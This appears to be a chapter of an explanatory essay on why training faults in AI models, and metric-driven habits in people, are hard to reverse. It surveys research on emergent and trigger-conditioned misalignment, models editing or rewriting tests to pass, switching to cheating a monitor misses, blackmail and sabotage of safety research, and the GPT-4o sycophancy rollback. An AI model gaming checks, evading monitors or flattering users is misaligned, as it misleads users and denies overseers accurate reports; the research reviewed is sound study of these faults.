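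The small number of examples needed may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. During training they repeatedly asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. Misaligned answers increased sharply in the first bad phase, and 40 examples in the good phase were enough to remove most of them. When the bad advice resumed, the model stayed aligned, as if the good phase had made it resistant.

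Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, so they rewrote the good answers to a similar length and ran the cycle again. The model could still recover, but most of the apparent speed of its realignment was gone. The recovery also gave it no lasting protection, as the second bad phase made it misaligned again. The researchers saw similar trends with medical advice.

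We can therefore learn little from a count of examples alone, since it can depend on features of the data that have nothing to do with good or bad advice. Wang and colleagues' 120 examples might still pass the same check.

Rao and colleagues trained only adapters in these experiments, as did Askin and colleagues in their tests of fine-tuning. Both groups could have undone all the changes by deleting the adapters. They retrained the models instead because they wanted to know what retraining does, and because a developer who has changed the model's own weights and kept no copy of the original can't simply delete the changes.

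### Bad behaviour that a particular prompt brings back

A retrained model can pass ordinary tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its old training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then appear aligned on the standard questions. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings (text as it is written in code), misaligned answers reappeared, even after all 10,000 examples.

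They found the same pattern when they mixed good and bad examples from the beginning. In one data set of recipes, every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. For example, it answered normally when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The bad answers went well beyond poisonous recipes, so the model had learned something broader that showed mainly when fish or the sea came up.

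The effect was larger with code. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions included instructions to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

On the recovery scale, where 1 is a full return, these models would score about 1 on the standard questions and clearly less on the others. Their good behaviour depends on the kind of question. Similarly, a former step-counter might accept every dinner invitation until he sees a friend wearing a Fitbit, then start declining them again.

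Dubiński and colleagues still cautiously recommend such training, because it often removes misalignment from ordinary conversations and makes it less frequent when the trigger is present. Their result doesn't directly contradict that of Wang and colleagues, because Dubiński's team retrained on general conversation rather than secure code. Examples from the original domain might have removed more of the hidden tendency.

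Choosing those examples requires knowing which domain caused the damage. Developers who don't know could look inside the model instead of guessing at triggers. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. It also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A similar check after retraining could show whether the feature had become less active or only the behaviour had changed. However, it would only detect problems involving features the developers already know to look for.

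### What the earlier training leaves inside

Even if behaviour returns in every situation anyone tests, the weights may not have. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, could measure this directly because they had made the original change by hand. They worked with five models of 3 to 14 billion weights, all of which normally refuse harmful requests. For each model they compared its internal activity on prompts that lead to refusal with its activity on prompts that don't. The average difference gave them a direction, d, associated with refusing. They then altered the weights to remove that direction from what each layer passes on:

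new W = W − d dᵀW

Here dᵀW picks out the part of W that points along d, and the formula subtracts it. In some models, only a fraction of it was subtracted. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a general collection of instructions and answers, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. Even that small share brought the refusal rate back up to 61%. SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion weights, recovered completely, and the average recovery across the five models was 0.69. Yet the training undid only 0.4% of the edit to the weights on average, so the models had largely started refusing again through some other internal mechanism.

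Further training with reinforcement learning recovered only 2% of the lost behaviour. Glass and colleagues caution against comparing the two methods because the data and settings differed, but they note that reinforcement learning gave a much weaker push towards refusing. One possible reason is the rule given earlier, that reward training can make an answer more common only if the model sometimes produces it, since these models hardly ever refused.

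Blocking some of the internal features behind misalignment can fail in a similar way. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified features that control emergent misalignment in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then penalised the model for strengthening them while it trained on bad advice. This reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six subject areas, with little loss in the quality of the model's answers. The misalignment came back when training went on for much longer. Their evidence suggests that it had moved to other features or layers.

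Traces of the old training could persist even when two models behave almost identically. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of tiny image networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both were then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

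In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks soon reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they still disagreed on about 3% of the images. Mutlu also scored how much their internal activity differed, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the average was 0.190 after 50,000 shared training steps, so the difference had not faded.

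These networks are tiny compared with a chatbot, and the differences between them weren't necessarily harmful. With enough labelled examples, a simple classifier could extract almost the same information about the digits from either network. Mutlu's experiment is better evidence that networks with the same test scores can differ internally than that anything harmful survives retraining.

Earlier training can affect a later correction in a more practical way. Developers sometimes try to make a model *unlearn* particular data, for example because it is private. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on that data. Retraining from scratch without the data is too expensive, so developers often use cheaper methods that work only with the data to be removed. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by repeatedly increasing the model's error on that data.

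Yu and colleagues prove that methods of this kind can't generally reach the ideal if the model learned in stages. A model with a single weight, w, shows the main idea. Suppose it predicts w × x for an input x whose correct answer is y. Each unlearning step increases the squared error by changing w to

w + 2ηx(wx − y)

where η is the size of the step. Now take two models that learned from the same data in different orders and ended up with slightly different values of w. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 + 2ηx². If x is 1 and η is 0.025, the gap grows by 5% a step and is over 11 times as large after 50 steps. Both models can't end up matching the same ideal. The proof covers linear models with many weights, where the gap also grows exponentially.

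Yu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Llama and Qwen language models of 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each base model on four data sets, one of which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and varied only where that data set came in the sequence. Then they applied the same unlearning procedure to the refusals. The order of training changed the outcome every time, and the drop in accuracy on a set of school maths problems varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

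The models usually unlearned refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. In one test on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. This could matter for a flattering chatbot, because developers usually train on ratings late in the process. But the unlearning methods tested only push a model away from its old answers, while fine-tuning on good answers also gives it replacements. The proof also doesn't cover methods that use the rest of the training data or that prepare for unlearning in advance.

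*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) studies training on preferences, which is closer to metric-driven change. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A setting called β affects the balance between fitting these preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen trained one set of copies of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, for 200 steps with β at 0.01. Pollanen trained a second set for 200 steps at 0.02, which the paper treats as stronger pressure, and then for 200 steps at 0.01.

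The two sets ended up different, which suggests that the earlier phase left a trace. Over five pairs of runs, the copies that had been through the 0.02 phase did worse on logic, averaging −0.12 against +0.29, where a positive score means the model favoured the correct answer. They also did worse at following formats and resisting false claims, though the difference on false claims was not statistically significant.

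The clearest lasting damage was to the model's abilities, and the evidence of a lasting change in sycophancy is weak. Even the loss of ability may be due to longer training, since the second set of copies trained for twice as long. There were also only three logic questions. In the usual derivation of the method, a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, so it isn't clear that the first phase applied more pressure.

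### Faults learned from a score

The main weakness of most of this evidence is that the researchers created the fault on purpose, by training a model to imitate bad answers or by editing its weights by hand. The flattering chatbot, by contrast, wrote its own answers, and training reinforced the ones that scored well. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, but they used a grader designed to reward wrong answers, whereas the chatbot's developers were trying to reward good ones.

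This difference could make metric-driven change harder to undo. A planted fault usually comes from a short, separate training phase, and the researchers already have a matching set of good examples. A model that optimises a score for weeks may learn useful skills and bad shortcuts together. Its developers may also have no better score to retrain it on, since they would probably have used a better one from the start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that they knew what misbehaviour to look for, could detect it easily, and compared models before and after only a brief period of fine-tuning.

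Studies of reward hacking are a closer match. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems. They had altered the tests to expect wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail, and they told the model about ways to cheat, such as making the program stop before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training.

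The cheating models also behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming. The researchers tested whether a model would use blackmail to block a system that could detect its misbehaviour, and whether it would frame a colleague to gain influence. Misalignment increased as the models learned to cheat. Models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes showed no such increase.

Jose and Stastny tried two ways of preventing this. The first, *inoculation prompting*, was to say in the training instructions that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that never cheated. The second was to train the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and held to that view in debate. After it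 learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, so changing what it said about cheating evidently didn't prevent the wider misalignment.

Both methods have to be used before or during the harmful training, so they don't show how to correct a model that has already learned to cheat. The study that Jose and Stastny set out to replicate, published by Anthropic in November 2025, offers some evidence on that. Its models learned to cheat in programming environments, then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a model later trained on human feedback was still misaligned in some contexts. Further training on a better signal therefore seems to have left part of the problem in place, much as it did with the planted faults.

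Filtering episodes of reward hacking out of the training data may not be enough either. Askin and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that misalignment still appears later. A developer who trains a new model on a cheating model's output could filter out the cheating and still pass on the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also examined models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they scored 0% on the test of broad misalignment, so learning to cheat doesn't always lead to broad misalignment. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, AI agents found ways to reduce both sycophancy and reward hacking in small open models through further training, but the models' test scores don't show what remained inside them afterwards.

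A corrected model may also relapse if it is trained on the same flawed score again. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model fills in a solution and can also edit the program that checks it, so it can earn full marks by making the program accept anything. The researchers first trained several models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating.

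After this first stage, the models almost never cheated. Then the researchers trained them to maximise their marks, and several started cheating within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat without those examples, ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems, and its honest performance fell sharply at the same time. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly cheated at all. Khalifa and colleagues weren't testing a cure, but their results show that a measured cheating rate near zero can hide a tendency to cheat that returns quickly once cheating is rewarded.

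*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes something similar within a single period of training. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B could edit the tests that marked their programs. At first they rewrote the tests badly, gained nothing and went back to writing proper solutions. But many of the problems were too hard for them, and when honest work stopped raising their scores, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that always passed. The cheating had faded because it earned no reward, while the scoring had not changed and would still reward a version that worked.

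Partly for this reason, developers put much of their effort into removing opportunities to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents trained to repair software sometimes looked for a later version in which the fault was already fixed. The developers added examples of good conduct before reinforcement learning, removed leaked solutions from the practice tasks, and had a separate agent search the tasks for loopholes until it could find no more. *IR³* (2026) proposes a way to correct a model afterwards. It separates the rewards the model appears to be pursuing into legitimate ones and exploits, then fine-tunes the model on the legitimate ones or penalises the exploits. Developers using it would still have to tell the two apart, which the original score failed to do.

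The most direct evidence that developers can remove score-driven cheating comes from a method they have to set up in advance. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on the same arithmetic game. They used a monitor that could detect only one type of cheating, because real monitors also miss some cheating. When they penalised the model for the cheating the monitor caught, it stopped cheating that way but learned another way, which it used on about 26% of problems, so it would have seemed honest to anyone relying on the monitor.

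They then gave the model two adapters, one to keep and one to throw away. Whenever the monitor detected cheating, training changed only the disposable adapter. Otherwise it changed both. The monitor never affected the score, so the model had no incentive to switch to a type of cheating the monitor would miss. The researchers also used separate programming problems, where cheating was impossible, to train the adapter they meant to keep.

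By the end of training, the model with both adapters was cheating on up to 38% of problems. After the researchers deleted the disposable adapter, it cheated on almost none. In a version of the game with no loopholes, it still solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than it had before training. Deleting both adapters would have removed this improvement along with the cheating.

The separation depended on how the researchers trained the adapters. When they let every attempt change both adapters and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of problems. The method also needs a monitor that catches at least some of the cheating, and the main test was a simple game in which the researchers could check every answer. If developers discover only after ordinary training that a chatbot flatters people, they have no adapter to delete. They can go back to an old checkpoint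 and lose what the model has learned since, or retrain it and search for the prompts that still make it flatter.

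## Correcting a hosted model and correcting released copies

After developers correct a model, they still have to get it to the people using the faulty version. How many they can reach depends on who controls the weights. A company that *hosts* a model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through an app or website, so it can change what every user gets. In an *open-weight release*, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Each downloaded copy stays as it is until somebody replaces or retrains it.

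### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how fast a host can act. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short statement of 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's longer account of 2 May explains what that meant in training.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence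 that it did so in general.

An invented example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. If the ratings count for 40%, the candid answer loses by 0.2 points, so training favours flattery even though the users' ratings haven't changed.

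Before launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

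The user trial was a poor check for flattery, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to earn better ones. A flattering model would probably do well. The testers' unease was vaguer, but it didn't depend on whether users approved.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, four days after the first users got the update, it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and none of them had to install anything to get the previous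 version back.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to explain even small updates, since it had expected this one to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. In training, it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still a proxy because someone could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that flatters them.

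The rollback restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, but that version may have flattered users too. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update. The rollback also came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement. OpenAI said the update had validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### What the rollback depended on

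GPT-4o did nothing to start its own correction. People had to notice the fault, and OpenAI had to be willing to act on it.

The problem was fairly easy to notice because the model praised almost any idea a user put to it. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the rollback followed widespread reports of the problem and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. On 30 April the software developer Simon Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story, and he found it notable that OpenAI had published a statement at all (Willison, 2025). OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but it says it was also monitoring internal signals, so we can't tell how long it would have taken to act without the public complaints.

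A subtler fault might have lasted much longer. If a chatbot were like the one that manipulated only susceptible users, most of its users would have nothing to complain about, and the people it manipulated might be pleased with it. The host could replace it within a day, but would first have to notice the fault.

OpenAI also had a reason to keep the update, since the users in its trial had liked it, and a company that cared only about ratings would have done so. But OpenAI could compare the ratings with its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. A person makes the same kind of comparison in the controlled use of a proxy, though OpenAI made it only after launch.

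### Why nobody can recall released weights

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's report on a review President Biden ordered in 2023, explains that developers who publish weights can't withdraw access to them or moderate how people use them. A website can delete the files, but anyone who has already downloaded them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

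The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting such releases or to rule out future restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks. It also pointed out that any restriction would work best on models that developers had not yet released.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that, as in 2024, there is no way to roll back every copy of a released model. If hosting sites remove the model, many casual users will struggle to find it, but a determined person can get it elsewhere.

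Companies that release weights also say that release can't be undone. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the two open-weight models and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes its weights, calls release irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which was written with help from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that also publishes its models, notes that a company can decide later to release a closed model but can't withdraw one it has already released. These companies benefit from open release, so they have little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

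A publisher also loses track of its model after release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a host can monitor usage, update its safety filters, cut off a user or shut the system down. A publisher can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. It may not know how many copies there are, so it can't measure how far a correction has reached. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models among its research aims. Developers can already put identifying marks in a model's weights, but people can defeat them with some effort. Even a perfect mark would only help the publisher find a faulty copy, and someone else would still have to replace it.

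### Old copies and derived models

The publisher of a faulty model can only offer a better version and hope that people adopt it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often people change the models they use. The study examined 323 open-source software projects that rely on openly available models, comparing 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases for changes.

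In 14.4% of these pairs, the models a project used changed in some way, compared with 38.1% for ordinary code libraries. Of the 1,426 changes to models, 88.6% added a model, 8.3% removed one, and 3.1% replaced one with another. When the number of models grew, it typically doubled. Developers apparently tend to add new models and leave the old ones running.

This is only indirect evidence about how people respond to a correction. Many of the projects may have had no faulty model to replace, and a serious public warning might prompt more of them to act. The study also had no category for a new version of the same model, so it could have missed some updates. But there is little sign here that a better version quickly replaces an old one.

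Many people use a *derived model*, which someone made by training the original model further for a particular purpose. Suppose a company releases a flattering chatbot and a teacher fine-tunes it into a Welsh tutor. Later the company publishes a corrected chatbot. The tutor will keep flattering its students until the teacher repeats the fine-tuning on the new version and tests the result, and the students switch to it. If half of the people who make derived models release a corrected version, and 60% of their users switch, the correction reaches 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of derived-model users. If other people have built their own products on the tutor, the correction may also fail to reach the users of those products.

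The teacher might also undo some of the correction by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A tutor built on the corrected chatbot could therefore behave worse than the chatbot.

A model can also descend from another through its training data. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines trained its open-weight model Inkling partly on data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Askin and colleagues' student models learned misalignment from their teachers' output, so a fault can pass between models this way, though nothing suggests that Inkling picked one up. Correcting the teacher afterwards would not correct the student.

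It is often unclear who should fix a derived model. Publishers usually attach a *model card*, which describes the model's purpose and performance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these cards can pass on information but can't divide responsibility between the original publisher and the people who build on its work. It proposes a safety card that would state, among other things, which models a new one descends from. The Welsh students could then at least find out that their tutor was built from a chatbot with a known fault.

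Anyone with the weights can retrain a model without waiting for the publisher. They might train the flattery out of the chatbot, or make it more flattering because their customers like it. They can also deliberately remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who lack the skill to do it themselves, and the publisher can't recall that version either.

Some developers therefore look for faults while they can still correct the model for everyone. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because it was worried about misuse. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled conditions, and then more people got access through Z.AI's service. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A period of hosting could also help developers find and correct flattery. A few days of ordinary use exposed flattery in GPT-4o that OpenAI's tests had missed,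 and OpenAI could still withdraw the faulty version.

### What released weights protect

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o for everybody because it controlled the hosted model, but the same control had let it give everybody the faulty update. Between Thursday and Friday it replaced a better model with a worse one, and ChatGPT's users couldn't keep the old version as they could have if its weights had been released.

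The invented chatbot from earlier endorsed users' false beliefs in 20% of its answers before training on ratings and 65% afterwards. If a host installs the flattering version, every user gets the 65% rate. If a publisher offers it as an update and 30% of users adopt it, the average rate is 33.5% (0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 20). Slow adoption therefore limits the harm from a faulty update, but it also prolongs the harm from a faulty first release that an update would repair.

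Released weights also keep a good version available after the publisher loses interest or goes out of business. A host can withdraw a model from everyone, as users attached to GPT-4o found when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism". The phrase is exaggerated, but people who depend on one operator must live with its mistakes until it corrects them.

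Outsiders can also study a released model in ways that a chat window doesn't allow. Glass and colleagues needed the weights to check what retraining had done to them. The NTIA adds that independent auditors can check a developer's safety claims, and that people who build on a model can add protections suited to its use. For example, someone making an online therapy chatbot might filter out harmful mental health advice that a general-purpose developer hadn't considered.

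None of this guarantees that a flaw gets fixed. Bengio and colleagues say that when more people examine a model, they are more likely to find its flaws, but they may still miss them. Someone who finds a flaw in a released model can fix their own copy and publish it, but will have the same trouble as the original publisher in getting others to use it. A user who finds a flaw in a hosted model can't fix it themselves, but if they persuade the host to fix it, everyone gets the correction.

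### Comparing how far corrections reach

The table compares overall recovery, k × R, in three cases with invented numbers. The R of 0.8 comes from the example of a retrained chatbot, and the R of 0.7 from the woman who gave up her step tracker.

| Correction | Reach (k) | Recovery among those reached (R) | Overall recovery (k × R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host replaces its chatbot for every user | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
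| A publisher offers the same fix and 30% of users adopt it | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 30% of people using a step tracker quit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The same fix produces more than three times as much overall recovery in the hosted chatbot as in the released one, whose result is much closer to that of the people with step trackers. If 30% of users adopted a perfect fix, with an R of 1, overall recovery would be only 0.3. A partial fix that reaches everyone can do better, so OpenAI's quick edit to the system prompt was worth making before the full rollback was ready.

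For a released model, k depends on whether we count copies or users. Suppose people have downloaded a model 1,000 times and ten of those copies get the fix. By copies, k is 0.01. But if those ten belong to large online services that serve 60% of the model's users, k is 0.6 by users, which is usually the better measure of harm. The NTIA notes that a company can build a closed product on an open model. Like any host, that company can correct the model for all its customers at once, but it can't correct anyone else's copy. The largest models need expensive computers to run, so a few such services may well serve most of their users.

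The copies that don't get the fix may also get worse. If 30% of users adopt the fix with an R of 0.8, and another 5% switch to a more flattering version with an R of −0.4, overall recovery is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.22. That is only slightly below the 0.24 it would be without the switch, but the average doesn't show who is in that 5%. People who enjoy being flattered have the least reason to install a more candid chatbot, so a correction may miss those who most need it. The same could be true of step trackers, if the people who quit most readily never cared much about the count.

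People are like released copies of a model in that someone has to reach each of them separately, even when one company controls the metric. GitHub could remove its streak counters from every profile in a day, but each developer would still have to decide whether to give up the habit. In contrast, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, it directly changed the model that had learned to flatter.

Correcting a person is also less predictable than updating a copy of a model. Unmodified copies of the same release have identical weights, so a fix that works on one will work on the others, but people may follow the same metric for different reasons. The lecture that freed Nguyen's student from worrying about her grade average presumably left some other listeners as worried about their grades as before.

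A released model can't install its own update, but John can take off his Fitbit without waiting for anyone else. He can also tell Shelley why he did it. Other climbers helped Nguyen in this way, and no institution had to organise it. People who have escaped a metric can help others escape it, but they have to do it through individual conversations.

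## How reliance by others makes reversal harder

John can quit his Fitbit on his own as long as nobody else uses his step count. But suppose his health insurer starts offering a discount for 10,000 steps a day, and a few years later his employer builds the discount into his pay. Taking off the wristband would then cost him money, even if he no longer cared about steps. This is an example of *entrenchment*, in which something becomes harder to reverse over time because other people or systems have come to rely on it.

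An entrenched arrangement differs from a habit, which belongs to one person. If John keeps glancing at his bare wrist after he quits, nobody else has to change anything for him to stop. Entrenchment also differs from physical irreversibility. Nobody can recall a model's released weights, even if the only person who downloaded them never uses them. Somebody could always reverse an entrenched arrangement, but doing so may be so burdensome that nobody does.

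In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that follows from this. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Suppose a university starts ranking its departments. In the first year it could drop the ranking with one email, but nobody has evidence against it. After ten years, everyone may know that departments have cut good courses to protect their rank. But by then the university divides its budget by rank, and applicants use the ranking to choose where to study.

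People sometimes notice the harm quickly. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update within days, before many of them could have come to rely on it, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It is harder to withdraw a ranking or a model that people have used for years.

### Leaving a ranking that carries on without you

In November 2022 Yale Law School stopped supplying data to *U.S. News & World Report*, whose ranking of American law schools Nguyen uses as an example of value capture. Yale complained that the ranking penalised schools for supporting public-interest work. Dozens of other schools followed, but the magazine kept ranking them all.

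Part of a law school's U.S. News rank comes from a survey in which law schools rate each other from 1 to 5. The magazine threw out the ratings submitted by schools that had boycotted the rankings by withholding their statistics. Excess of Democracy's *Did "boycotting" the USNWR law rankings affect those schools' peer scores?* reports that scores for the roughly 60 boycotting schools then fell by an average of 0.043 points, with 28 falling and 7 rising. Scores for the other 130 or so schools fell by an average of less than 0.01, with 36 falling and 29 rising.

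That is a small penalty, and it may not mean that anyone thought less of the boycotters. People presumably rate their own school generously, and the magazine had discarded those ratings. If 400 people rate a school 3.0 on average, and four of them are its own staff who each gave it a 5, removing those four ratings lowers the average by 0.02, which would be nearly half of the drop.

The boycott did the participating schools little harm, but it also achieved little, because the magazine could compile its ranking without their help. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* shows Stanford and Yale sharing first place in each of the next three years. The list names about 60 boycotters for the first of those years and about 40 for the third, so roughly 20 schools seem to have gone back to supplying data. Most of them ranked between 28th and 127th. Nearly all the boycotters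 in the top 14 kept boycotting, as did many near the bottom. One plausible reason is that applicants would know about Yale without a ranking, while a school in 60th place has close rivals that could overtake it.

It isn't clear whether applicants care less about the ranking than they used to. The law professors Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan compared changes in each school's rank with changes in how strongly students preferred it the following year, judging by where they enrolled. The legal news site Above the Law reported in 2025 that the correlations were all weak and often negative. Frye and Ryan conclude that the ranking matters less and less to applicants. But the correlations were weak at every point they examined, so weak correlations in recent years aren't evidence of a decline. Applicants might also ignore a move from 40th to 36th and still care a lot about the difference between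 1st and 100th.

In a 2026 survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58% of admissions officers said the rankings had lost some of their prestige in the last couple of years, up from 51% in 2023 but down from 62% in the previous survey. Yet most schools still take part, Above the Law reports. One officer feared that leaving would hurt a specialist programme that ranked higher than the school. Krystin Major of Kaplan said the rankings can affect recruitment, donations and even the jobs of a school's leaders.

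Some of these admissions officers call the rankings biased or contrived. Like the administrators in Espeland and Sauder's research, they are responding to an incentive and have not adopted the metric as their own standard of judgement.

European universities have found that some rankings are easier to leave than others. Utrecht University stopped supplying data to rankings, and Times Higher Education dropped it from its world ranking in September 2023. But a rival company, QS, still listed Utrecht in its 2024–2025 ranking without the university's data. The University of Zurich's *Rankings* explains that the university left the Times Higher Education ranking first partly because some rankings need universities to supply data, while others evaluate them regardless. Sorbonne University stopped supplying data to Times Higher Education from 2026 and so will no longer appear in its rankings.

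A university can, however, stop using rankings in its own decisions without anyone's permission. Zurich objected that rankings encourage universities to publish more papers instead of better ones, and it wants to keep such measures from affecting how it judges its researchers. The Sorbonne has decided to cancel its subscription to Web of Science, a commercial database used for counting citations, and use open databases instead. These changes could undo much of the damage inside a university even if QS keeps ranking it.

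### When everyone would rather leave together

People can also stay with something because everyone else has. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) measured this for TikTok and Instagram among more than 1,000 American college students.

They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Then they described a larger study in which all participating students at the university would deactivate. It would go ahead if two-thirds of the university's students signed up. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to join, and finally whether they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to leave, themselves included. Real money was at stake, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

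| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs to leave if the other students are also being paid to leave | $40 | $36 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |

The same people who wanted $59 to give up TikTok alone would therefore have paid $28 for nobody to have it. If a month in which nobody has TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a month in which everyone has it is worth −$28. Leaving alone is worth $59 less than that, or −$87. Users are worse off on TikTok than they would be if nobody had it, but much worse off still if only they leave. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$10 for staying and −$57 for leaving alone.

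Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. When they asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. They repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which people can use without making others feel excluded. Students still valued those apps when asked to consider everyone losing them, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result.

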